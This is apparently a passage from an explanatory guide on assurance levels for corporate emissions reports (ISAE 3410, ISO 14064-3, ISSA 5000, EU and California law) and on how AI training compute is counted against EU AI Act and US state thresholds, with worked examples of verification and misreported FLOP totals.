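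| Outside confirmation | Consider whether to seek it | None |
| Analytical procedures | Form an expectation precise enough to identify a material misstatement | Form an expectation |
| Unexpected results | Ask, obtain evidence for the answer, and perform other procedures as necessary | Ask, then consider whether other procedures are necessary |
| Risky estimates | Test the estimate, test the controls behind it, or make an independent estimate | Check the method and its consistency, then consider whether other procedures are necessary |
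| Adjustments to the total | Examine material adjustments | Ask about material adjustments |

A client that wants more than the minimum can choose extra procedures from the middle column. For example, it could agree on a limited engagement that includes outside confirmation of the largest fuel purchases, though the conclusion would still provide only limited assurance.

### How ISO 14064-3 treats the two levels

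The main text of ISO 14064-3, which many verifiers outside the accounting profession use, describes a reasonable engagement, and an annex that ISO added in 2019 sets out what changes for a limited one. In a limited engagement, the verifier relies mainly on inquiry and analytical procedures, its expectations need not be precise, and tests of controls are optional. The verifier must follow up potential material misstatements until it can reach a conclusion about them.

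The ISO annex differs from ISAE 3410 mainly in its reason for letting a limited verifier do less, which is that the verifier assumes the company's controls are reliable. According to the guidance, this assumption should come from earlier work, so a verifier typically accepts a limited engagement only after verifying the same company at the reasonable level. The guidance also says that a new assurance programme generally should not start with limited assurance, because the verifier still has to find out how well the company manages its data. One example it gives is a programme that requires reasonable assurance every five years and allows limited assurance in between.

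ISAE 3410 has no such sequence. The verifier asks about the control environment in every limited-assurance engagement, including the first, and a company can obtain limited assurance every year without ever having its controls tested.

There are smaller differences too:

- **Changing the level.** ISO does not allow a change during a verification. The verifier has to document its reasons and start a new one. ISAE 3000, which applies alongside ISAE 3410, is less strict and allows a justified change.
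- **Site visits.** Under ISO, a limited verifier must visit the place where the company compiles the total, unless it already knows how the company does this there. ISAE 3410 leaves the decision to the verifier.
- **Control tests.** At the reasonable level, ISO's guidance expects tests of controls but does not require them. ISAE 3410 makes them mandatory in the two situations listed in the table.
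- **Estimates.** ISO's guidance recommends that a reasonable verifier both test the controls over an estimate and produce its own figure or range. ISAE 3410 lets the verifier choose among three approaches.

Under ISO, materiality works the same way for limited and reasonable assurance, so if a misstatement of 10,000 tonnes would matter to users, it still matters when the client has paid for less testing.

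### Would a limited engagement find the faulty meter?

The 200,000-tonne factory in the EU ETS example under-reported its emissions by 16,000 tonnes because a wrongly set sensor made its main gas meter read 10% too low. Suppose the same factory stands in a country without emissions trading and is its owner's only site. The owner publishes a carbon report and hires a verifier for limited assurance under ISAE 3410. The verifier sets materiality at the same 10,000 tonnes.

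The assurance provider first reconciles the report with the meter log, and the two agree. It then asks how often the factory calibrates its meters. The energy manager truthfully answers that it does so every two years and that the last calibration was on schedule. He doesn't mention the new sensor, because nobody has asked about repairs and he may not know about it.

Next, the verifier compares the total with last year's. Production has not changed, but emissions have fallen from 216,000 tonnes to 200,000 (about 7%). If the company has been running an energy-saving programme, the verifier would expect a fall and may make no further enquiries. If the fall is unexpected, the verifier asks the manager, who says that a contractor tuned the boilers last winter and that he believes this explains it. That sounds plausible. A careful verifier would notice that the drop is larger than materiality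 and ask for the contractor's report, but ISAE 3410 leaves that to the verifier's judgement.

So the verifier could easily miss the fault. Suppose, again using invented percentages as in the EU ETS example, that the comparison with last year has a 60% chance of leading the verifier to ask a question, and that the manager's answer satisfies the verifier half the time. The comparison then exposes the fault in 30% of cases. Suppose also that the question about calibration has a 10% chance of exposing it. If the two are independent, the chance of missing the fault is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%, compared with 4% for the three tests in the EU ETS example.

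If the gas supplier had its own meter, the verifier could also compare the company's meter readings with the supplier's invoices. If this test had the same 80% chance of finding the fault as before, the chance of missing it would fall from 63% to about 13% (0.63 × 0.2). The company's accounts department probably has the invoices, so the comparison would not need a site visit.

A different answer from the manager could also change the result. If he said a technician had replaced the pressure sensor in December and nobody had calibrated the meter since, the verifier would have good reason to suspect a material misstatement. The verifier would then have to investigate, and would probably find the wrong setting.

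The outcome also depends on what else the report covers. If the owner had five such factories and reported a million tonnes, the missing 16,000 would lower the total by 1.6%, which is hard to notice in a group-wide comparison. With materiality at 5%, or 50,000 tonnes, the error would not be material to the group's report, and a reasonable-assurance engagement on that report might miss it too. The EU ETS avoids this problem by applying materiality to each site.

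If the factory were in the EU ETS, another verifier would already have verified its emissions to reasonable assurance. The verifier of the corporate report could use that work, provided it communicated with that verifier about the scope, timing and findings and evaluated the evidence.

### Why corporate reporting began at this level

One common reason for choosing limited assurance is that the data were immature. According to the guidance in ISAE 3410, published in 2012, companies' systems for recording emissions were expected to become more sophisticated and better documented over time. In a small company or a new system, controls may be only informal. For example, a colleague might look over a spreadsheet but leave no record. A reasonable-assurance engagement then takes much more work.

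Supply-chain estimates are another reason. The company doesn't keep the source data for most of its Scope 3 emissions, and the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition warns that common methods can be imprecise or produce widely varying results. To give reasonable assurance, a verifier would need evidence from suppliers with whom it has no contract. The third reason is cost. Every additional test takes time, and a company reporting voluntarily can choose to buy fewer tests.

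Cost is the most convincing of the three reasons. Immature data make errors more likely, so under the audit risk model a verifier should test more. ISO states that limited assurance cannot make up for missing evidence, and it advises companies to start with a reasonable engagement, which is the opposite of what most did. The practical argument for starting with limited assurance is that many first-year reports might have failed a reasonable engagement, and companies might then have avoided assurance altogether. A limited engagement at least gets them to document their methods and correct the errors the verifier finds. This argument is reasonable if the company later moves to reasonable assurance, but much weaker if it never does.

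### What the law requires

Lawmakers in the EU and California both planned to require limited assurance first and reasonable assurance later. The EU has since dropped its plan to require reasonable assurance.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires limited assurance on a company's sustainability report, including its emissions. The 2022 version also required the European Commission to assess whether reasonable assurance was feasible and, if so, to adopt standards for it by October 2028. The 2026 simplification package removed that requirement. It also limited the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, which greatly reduced the number of companies that need assurance under the directive. Companies can still choose to buy reasonable assurance.

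California's SB 253, passed in 2023, applies to companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion. For Scope 1 and 2 emissions, which a company can measure or read off its energy bills, the law provides for limited assurance from 2026 and reasonable assurance from 2030. Scope 3 reporting starts in 2027, and assurance for it would start in 2030, at the limited level only.

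The California Air Resources Board, which administers the law, set 10 August 2026 as the first reporting deadline and announced that it would not require assurance for that round, a more lenient start than the statute suggests. Business groups have also challenged the law in court, so a company planning for 2030 should check that the date still applies.

### What ISSA 5000 changes

IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance* (2025), a set of answers from the board's staff, confirms that ISSA 5000 will replace ISAE 3410 for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The board approved the withdrawal of ISAE 3410 in March 2025. The change applies even when a company publishes its emissions in a separate statement rather than in a wider sustainability report.

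National rules can delay the change. If a country's law requires its own version of ISAE 3410, verifiers can continue to use it, but they can't claim that the engagement complies with the IAASB's standards. The same applies to ISAE 3000 in countries that use it and have not yet adopted ISSA 5000. The IAASB's *Understanding International Standard Sustainability Assurance 5000* lists Australia among the adopters and notes that countries generally permit early use. A client should therefore check which standard the engagement letter names, particularly for financial years that start in 2027.

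ISSA 5000 covers all sustainability information, from emissions to workplace injuries. According to IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000* (2025), the standard is self-contained except for references to the standards on quality management and the ethics code. A carbon verifier no longer has to combine a general standard with a special one for greenhouse gases.

ISSA 5000 largely keeps the contrast between the two levels and also sets out separate requirements for each. Accounting Today's *IAASB adds guidance on sustainability assurance* reports that the board has published an extract for each level. The most visible change is in how the standard words risk assessment. In a limited engagement, the verifier assesses risk for each disclosure, such as total Scope 1 emissions, while in a reasonable engagement the verifier assesses it for each assertion within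 the disclosure. This is close to the distinction ISAE 3410 already makes between types of emissions and assertions, so a verifier in a limited engagement could still treat the factory's gas as one item and overlook the meter.

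## What the higher level adds, and how to read the report

In the faulty-meter example, reasonable assurance was far more likely to find the error, but the percentages were invented. Studies of real carbon reports provide good evidence that companies with assurance report differently from companies without it, but much less evidence about the step from limited to reasonable assurance. Experiments on how readers interpret the two levels give clearer results.

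### Does reasonable assurance catch more errors?

An ideal test would randomly assign similar companies to the two levels of assurance and count the errors left in their reports. But companies usually choose their own level, and nobody can count errors that every check has missed. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, such as restatements, which are changes to figures a company has already published.

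In March 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked for public comments on climate disclosure, and listed companies could expect closer scrutiny. In *Emissions Restatements after the SEC’s Request for Public Input on Climate-Related Disclosures*, Aobdia, Köchling and colleagues (2025) studied Scope 1 restatements of at least 5% by 439 public and 108 private US companies that answered the Carbon Disclosure Project's yearly questionnaire between 2011 and 2023. Public companies restated in 2.6% of company-years before the request and in 12.2% from 2021 to 2023. Among private companies, which the SEC does not oversee, the rate rose only from 1.7% to 4.1%. The median upward restatement was about 22%.

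Companies that already had assurance before the request made fewer upward restatements after it, but just as many downward ones. An upward restatement means the company had reported too little, so verifiers may have been catching the errors that made their clients look good. But Aobdia and colleagues found the same pattern at companies whose boards oversaw climate issues and at companies with many institutional investors. Some of the apparent effect of assurance could therefore come from better management or closer outside attention. The comparison is also between assurance and no assurance, so it doesn't measure how much the higher level adds.

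*On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting* (Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon, 2024) compared reported figures using 19,950 yearly observations of listed companies from 2016 to 2021. Companies with assurance reported a 9.5% higher carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) than similar companies without it. This may be because companies without assurance leave out sources or choose favourable assumptions. But companies with unusually high emissions may also face more pressure to buy assurance, and the study can't rule this out. It too treats assurance as a yes-or-no variable.

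*Carbon Accounting Quality* (Gipper, Sequeira and Shi, 2024) comes closest to addressing the question. It measured quality by how far a company's reported emissions deviated from the level a model predicted, and by two measures from survey data. Companies with assurance had better scores, and the link was stronger when the assurance was "more thorough and pervasive". This supports the case for reasonable assurance, but only indirectly, because a limited engagement can also be thorough.

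### How selection can mislead

Selection is a problem for all these studies because careful companies may be more likely to buy assurance, or to buy the higher level. An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 careful companies misstate their emissions 5% of the time and 100 careless ones 25% of the time. Sixty of the careful companies and 20 of the careless ones buy reasonable assurance, and the rest buy limited assurance. Suppose verifiers find no misstatements at either level.

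| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Misstated reports | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | 60 | 20 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 10% |
| Limited assurance | 40 | 80 | 2 + 20 = 22 | 18% |

A researcher who compared the two error rates would conclude that reasonable assurance removes almost half of all errors, even though it removes none in this example. Controlling for size and industry helps only if those variables also reflect how careful a company is.

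Two results from Gipper and colleagues make it less likely that selection explains the benefit of assurance in general. Quality was better only in the scopes the verifier had covered, whereas a careful company would presumably do well in all of them. Quality also improved within the same companies after three EU countries made assurance compulsory. California plans to move from limited to reasonable assurance in 2030, which could provide a similar test of the two levels because the law would change the level for all the companies at once.

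Restatements are also an ambiguous measure. A restatement in a company's first year with a new verifier probably means the verifier found an old error, while one after five years with the same verifier probably means the verifier missed an error earlier. *Choice of Assurance Provider and Impact on Quality of Sustainability Reporting* (Bentley-Goode, Simnett and colleagues, 2024) used data from 32 countries and found more restatements when the verifier was an accounting firm. It treats this as a sign of higher quality, while Aobdia's team treats fewer restatements as the good outcome. Both readings can be right, depending on when the error arose.

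Many restatements update the scope, method or definitions behind a figure rather than correct an error. The Journal of Accountancy separates these updates from error corrections and regards both as improvements. FM magazine's *Sustainability disclosures* describes an analysis of UK companies by the audit firm Deloitte, in which 44% of changes to earlier figures came from new methods and 29% from errors.

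So the case for reasonable assurance still depends mainly on its stricter procedures. The research is consistent with that case but gives no reliable estimate of how many more errors the higher level would catch.

### Do readers notice the difference?

Few sustainability reports carry a reasonable-assurance conclusion. *Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) cites figures for the roughly 1,000 largest listed US companies. Fewer than 10% of those that published a sustainability report for 2023 chose that level.

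An early experiment suggested that the level of assurance matters little to readers. In *Assurance of sustainability reports*, Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009) used a questionnaire to vary whether a report had assurance, at which level, and from whom. Assurance made the report seem more reliable, but the level had no significant effect on its own. It mattered only in combination with the type of verifier. Readers had more confidence in a leading accounting firm than in a specialist consultant at the reasonable level, but the type of verifier made no difference at the limited level.

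The wording of the report may help only some readers tell the two levels apart. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, tested sentences that compare the evidence and assurance in a limited engagement with those in a reasonable one. The rules at the time required such sentences only in limited-assurance reports, and under those rules only participants who knew more about assurance could distinguish the levels.

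Bhaskar and colleagues compared readers with auditors directly. They recruited 110 auditors, with an average of 8.7 years' experience, and 117 MBA students, who stood in for non-professional investors. Each participant read a water-use disclosure from a fictional electronics manufacturer and an assurance report at one of the two levels. They then rated from 1 to 11 their confidence that the disclosure was fairly stated, accurate and complete. The table shows the average ratings.

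| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 7.52 | 5.80 | 1.72 |
| MBA students | 7.38 | 6.49 | 0.89 |

The students distinguished between the levels, but they lowered their confidence for limited assurance only about half as much as the auditors did. Chance could explain the small gap between the groups at the reasonable level, but the students were significantly more confident than the auditors at the limited level.

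The gap of 0.69 points is modest, and the auditors whose ratings serve as the benchmark may themselves have been too confident or too cautious. The gap could well be larger in practice, because the researchers asked participants about the level of assurance and made them try again if they answered wrongly, whereas an ordinary reader may skip the assurance report. One of the large audit firms, which sell both levels of assurance, supported the study with a grant.

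### Checking a report

The conclusion is the best place to start, because it normally names the figure, the period and the criteria. CFA Institute (2024) quotes the conclusion on Coca-Cola's 2022 emissions, in which the verifier states that "we are not aware of any material modifications" that the company should make to its "Schedule of Selected Greenhouse Gas Emissions Indicators". This wording shows that the assurance is limited and covers only selected figures. Coca-Cola wrote the criteria itself, in its Carbon Accounting Manual.

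In the United States, verifiers often call a limited engagement a "review" and a reasonable one an "examination". Readers can't identify the level by searching a report for the word "reasonable", because it can also appear in a limited one. The Coca-Cola verifier, for example, writes that its evidence provides "a reasonable basis for our conclusion", but the conclusion itself gives only limited assurance.

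| What to check | Where to look | When to be cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Title and conclusion | The verifier calls the work a "review" or gives a negative conclusion |
| Figure and period | Conclusion | The conclusion covers "selected" figures or a different year |
| Criteria | Conclusion, then the criteria themselves | The company wrote them or has not published them |
| Boundary | The company's notes to its figures | Joint ventures or leased sites are missing |
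| Exclusions | The company's notes and the verifier's description of its scope | A large source is missing from either |
| Materiality | Sometimes in the verifier's report; otherwise ask | An error below that size could change your decision |
| Reliance on management | The verifier's summary of its work | Most of the procedures are interviews |
| Qualifications | Conclusion and the explanation of its basis | The verifier uses words such as "except for" |
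| Independence | The verifier's statement about itself | The verifier helped to calculate the figure |

A company may use its own criteria, but the reader then needs to see them. Under the AUASB guidance, verifiers should take special care when a company's rules differ from those its industry normally uses. Official rules can also be unsuitable for purposes the regulator didn't write them for. For example, emission factors for one region can give misleading results in another.

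The boundary can change the reported figure a great deal without any error. Suppose a company owns half of a plant that emits 100,000 tonnes a year, and another firm operates it. If the criteria count emissions by ownership share, the company reports 50,000 tonnes from the plant. If they count only the plants the company controls, it reports none. A verifier could give a clean conclusion in both cases, so anyone comparing two companies needs to know which method each used.

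A company may leave an emissions source out of its figures, or include it but leave it out of the verifier's engagement. According to AUASB, it may be unreasonable for a company with significant Scope 1 emissions to report only Scope 2. Leaving out Scope 3 estimates can be appropriate if they are too uncertain to test.

The summary of the verifier's work is most worth reading in a limited engagement, where it can show how far the verifier relied on managers' answers. "We asked management about the calibration of meters" describes much weaker evidence than "we inspected calibration certificates for the three largest meters". If the summary is too general to show which kind of evidence the verifier gathered, a user with enough influence can ask for the list of procedures.

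Verifiers can also modify their conclusions. In a qualified conclusion, the verifier accepts the figure "except for" a stated problem, such as missing records at one site. In an adverse conclusion, the verifier finds that the figure as a whole doesn't comply with the criteria. In a disclaimer, the verifier gives no conclusion because it couldn't get enough evidence. KPMG (2025) expects modified conclusions to become less common as companies' reporting matures, but notes that most global companies still struggle to collect consistent data from their whole value chain. A qualified conclusion can be more useful than an unmodified one with a narrower scope, because it shows the reader where the problem is.

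### Two conclusions on the same figure

A hypothetical paper company reports Scope 1 emissions of 84,000 tonnes for 2025, which it calculated using its own carbon manual. A verifier could word the two conclusions as follows.

Reasonable assurance:

> In our opinion, the company has calculated its Scope 1 emissions of 84,000 tonnes for 2025, in all material respects, in accordance with its carbon manual.

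Limited assurance:

> Based on the work we performed, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company has not calculated its Scope 1 emissions of 84,000 tonnes for 2025, in all material respects, in accordance with its carbon manual.

| What a user might want to know | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Does the figure comply with the manual? | Yes, in the verifier's opinion | Unsaid |
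| How large would a material error be? | Unsaid | Unsaid |
| Which sites does the manual count? | Unsaid | Unsaid |
| How uncertain are the measurements? | Unsaid | Unsaid |
| Did the verifier test the meters or only ask about them? | Unsaid | Unsaid |
| Are the Scope 2 and 3 figures right? | Unsaid | Unsaid |

Suppose the verifier set materiality at 5%, or 4,200 tonnes. If the reasonable-assurance opinion is right, a correct calculation under the manual would give a figure between about 79,800 and 88,200 tonnes. The limited-assurance conclusion would give the reader less reason to believe that the correct figure is within that range.

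A user who needs to know whether emissions were below 85,000 tonnes could not rely on either conclusion alone. An error of 1,500 tonnes would be immaterial to the verifier but would put the company above the limit.

### How companies overstate a conclusion

The invented paper company's total emissions, including Scope 2 and 3, are 700,000 tonnes. The company announces on its website that "an independent firm has verified our carbon footprint", but the verifier looked only at the 84,000 tonnes of Scope 1 emissions, which is 12% of the total. Readers can find this share by dividing the figure in the verifier's conclusion by the total in the company's report. An accurate announcement would mention Scope 1 and the level of assurance.

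The company also produced 120,000 tonnes of paper and advertises emissions of 0.7 tonnes per tonne of paper. The verifier checked the emissions but not the production figure, so its conclusion doesn't cover the ratio. XRB's *ISAE (NZ) 3410* excludes such performance indicators from its scope, and a company that wants assurance on one has to ask for it separately.

Another mistake is to quote a negative conclusion as a positive one. If the company received limited assurance and writes "our auditors confirm that we emitted 84,000 tonnes", it claims an opinion the verifier never gave. Even reasonable assurance would not support that sentence, because the opinion allows for immaterial errors and depends on the manual. The company could instead write, "Our verifier provided limited assurance on our 2025 Scope 1 emissions and found nothing to suggest a material misstatement."

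Companies can also use assurance on one year to support a claim about a trend. Suppose the paper company reported 105,000 tonnes for 2019, without assurance, and now advertises a 20% fall since then. If the correct figure for 2019 was 95,000 tonnes, emissions fell by less than 12%. The verifier's conclusion on 2025 could be sound, but it would not cover the error in the 2019 figure.

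## What a reported compute figure contains and what the law asks of it

The amount of compute an AI developer uses for training can determine whether it must notify a regulator, test its model for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents. The EU has published detailed rules for calculating this amount, while California's law gives only a short definition.

### The thresholds

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities",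 meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The model is then classed as one "with systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect a year later.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above the threshold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
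| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it against cyberattacks | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report before release and report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | $1 million per violation |
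| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents, undergo annual independent audits | Civil penalties |

California classes a developer as "large" if its annual revenue is above $500 million. The state's definition of training compute covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, and it doesn't mention the compute used to generate training data. A single figure may therefore not meet both California's and the EU's requirements.

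### What happens at 10^25 FLOP

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold, or of learning that its model will reach it. Developers often learn this before reaching the threshold, because they reserve chips and money well in advance. Under the guidelines, they should therefore estimate training compute before the main pre-training run, the long first stage in which the model learns from most of its data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that developers typically know one to three weeks before this run starts that the model will exceed the threshold.

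If the estimate is below 10^25, the developer has to keep tracking the model's compute, even after release. Further training by the same developer counts towards the model's total, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it through updates.

The notification must give the amount of compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it. The developer can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and can't rely on safety measures it has taken or plans to take. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model just above 10^25 should have a better chance than one at 10^26. The extra duties still apply while the Commission decides.

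These duties can still apply to a model with a compute figure below the threshold, because the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities or its impact on the market.

### Will the thresholds change?

The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, without the full legislative process. Bertuzzi (2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 because 10^25 would also capture older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

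There is also an argument for lowering the threshold, because training methods keep improving and developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. Erben and colleagues accept this point but think regulators have too few people to assess all the models a lower threshold would capture.

The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that, as of April, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. The EU's AI Act amendments, which took effect in July, left the timetable for the general-purpose AI model rules unchanged, according to the National Law Review. A developer near 10^25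 should therefore plan on the current threshold.

The United States has no federal compute threshold in force. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set the same threshold and require developers to submit their models to a federal evaluation programme.

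### What the EU count includes

The European Commission's rules for counting training compute are in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). In May 2026 the Commission's web page for the guidelines still listed the version of 18 July 2025. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so they are the obvious criteria for an assurance engagement.

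The guidelines use two counts of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, training compute means only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. To check whether a model exceeds the 10^25 threshold, the developer needs the cumulative training compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The table applies this rule to common activities.

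| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs this one learns to imitate (distillation) | No |
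| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed data experiments whose results the developer discards | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

Some of these distinctions are hard to apply. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, but it can leave all 100 out if they came from a failed experiment and it used none of them. A developer could be tempted to call the first 90 samples a failed experiment and count only the last 10.

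In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of a parent model. The compute used to train the parent doesn't count, but the rule on synthetic data suggests that the compute used to generate those outputs does if they are not public.

The guidelines also have no specific rule for training that the developer abandons before returning to an earlier saved copy of the model. Erben and colleagues would exclude this training from the count. The exclusion for compute that helps only through lessons learnt by humans suggests the same treatment, but the developer and the verifier should agree on this in writing before the work starts. They should cite the guidelines by quoting the rule or naming the section of the annex, because several of the internal paragraph references are wrong. For example, paragraph 15 refers to paragraph 115 for the definition of training compute, which is in paragraph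 118.

### The two formulas

The European Commission describes two ways to estimate compute and allows developers to use any other that is accurate enough. The hardware-based estimate starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran, in seconds, H each chip's peak operations per second, and U the utilisation, which is the average share of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours to train. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

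The architecture-based estimate starts from the model. For many large language models, the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the pieces of text the model learns from. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. About two are in the forward pass, when the model processes the token, and about four are in the backward pass, when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

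This formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters in such models. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, using the larger number would make the estimate eight times too high.

The short formula also omits some operations whose number depends on text length. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more.

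In the hardware-based formula, utilisation is usually the least certain input. It typically lies between 20% and 60% for language models, according to Erben and colleagues. Peak speed can also cause mistakes because it depends on the number format. Chips often run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit, so a developer who takes the wrong line from the data sheet could get a compute figure that is wrong by a factor of two. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format.

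Both formulas give an approximate number of operations. Their results are usually close when developers publish all the inputs, but can differ by up to a factor of two when researchers have to guess some of them.

### A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It uses the architecture-based formula:

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

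It reports this figure, concludes that the model is below the EU threshold, and doesn't notify the Commission. The hardware-based formula gives the same result if 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, ran for 26 days at 40% utilisation.

But the developer left out two parts. Before training, an older in-house model of the same size generated 2 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and the developer kept the best 200 billion for the training data. Generating text takes only forward passes, at 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the 2 trillion tokens took 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer never published the text, so all of this compute counts, including the part used for the 1.8 trillion tokens it discarded.

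After pre-training, the developer used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from the ones that score well. The model generated 1 trillion tokens of answers, using two operations per parameter for each token, and then trained on them, using six. Together these steps took 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Part of the work | FLOP | In the reported figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
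| Non-public synthetic data | 0.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Correct total | 10.2 × 10^24 | |

The correct total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is above the threshold. The omitted 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP is about 13% of the reported figure.

A developer could make this mistake without intending to deceive. Entering the parameters and tokens of the pre-training run into the short formula gives an answer that looks complete, and different teams may have done the three parts of the work on different clusters. Reinforcement learning is only 8% of the correct total here, but the omission could easily be larger. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training.

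The result also depends on which compute the criteria include. Erben and colleagues would prefer to count only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, which excludes synthetic data generation. They point out that synthetic data is reusable and that an auditor can hardly tell which model produced it. Under their rule, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24 and the model would be below the threshold. But they acknowledge that the recitals of the AI Act count synthetic data generation, and the Commission followed them.

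### Does the 30% margin excuse the omission?

A developer must give an estimate that is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For a reported 9 × 10^24, the range is 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The correct total lies inside this range, so the developer might argue that it followed the rules.

This argument is weak. The margin exists because precise estimates can be difficult, particularly before training is complete, and it doesn't allow a developer to leave out work that the counting rules include. A developer that knows about the synthetic data and the reinforcement learning also can't claim that 9 × 10^24 is its best judgement of the total. The AI Act itself has no margin, because it applies when the amount of compute "is greater than" 10^25.

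The developer would have a better case if it had left out the two items by mistake. It could then say that it had tried to count everything and that its result was within 30% of the correct figure. That might reduce a fine, but the model would still be above the threshold.

For a verifier, the distinction between estimation error and omission resembles one in the EU ETS, where uncertainty that the monitoring rules permit is not a misstatement. If the developer estimates utilisation at 40% and the true value is 42%, the difference falls within the error margin. Leaving out the reinforcement learning compute is a misstatement, because the developer didn't apply the criteria.

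A developer that counts everything may still have two defensible estimates. In the example, chips running at 45% utilisation instead of 40% would have performed about 1.01 × 10^25 operations in pre-training alone, and the developer's logs might be consistent with either rate. Under the guidelines, the duty to notify depends on the estimated value, not the top of its range, and the developer may choose the estimation method. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold can therefore pick the lower estimate, as long as it honestly considers that estimate accurate to within 30%. It must document its assumptions and the uncertainty, so a verifier or the Commission can at least see the choice.

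With a margin of 30%, a reported figure's range includes the threshold of 10^25 if the figure is between 10^25 / 1.3 and 10^25 / 0.7, or about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25. An estimate outside these limits is enough to show which side of the threshold the model is on, provided it meets the Commission's accuracy requirement.

If the developer corrected its figure and notified the Commission, it would report 1.0 × 10^25, since the rules call for two significant figures. The law applies only above the threshold, and a reader couldn't tell from the rounded figure whether the model was slightly above it or exactly at it, so the developer should keep the unrounded calculation.

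### Companies that modify the model

An error in the reported figure can also affect other companies. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model, for example by training it further on legal documents, normally doesn't take on a developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it does if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model has systemic risk, the company then has all the duties of a developer of such a model, including notification. Otherwise its duties cover only the modification.

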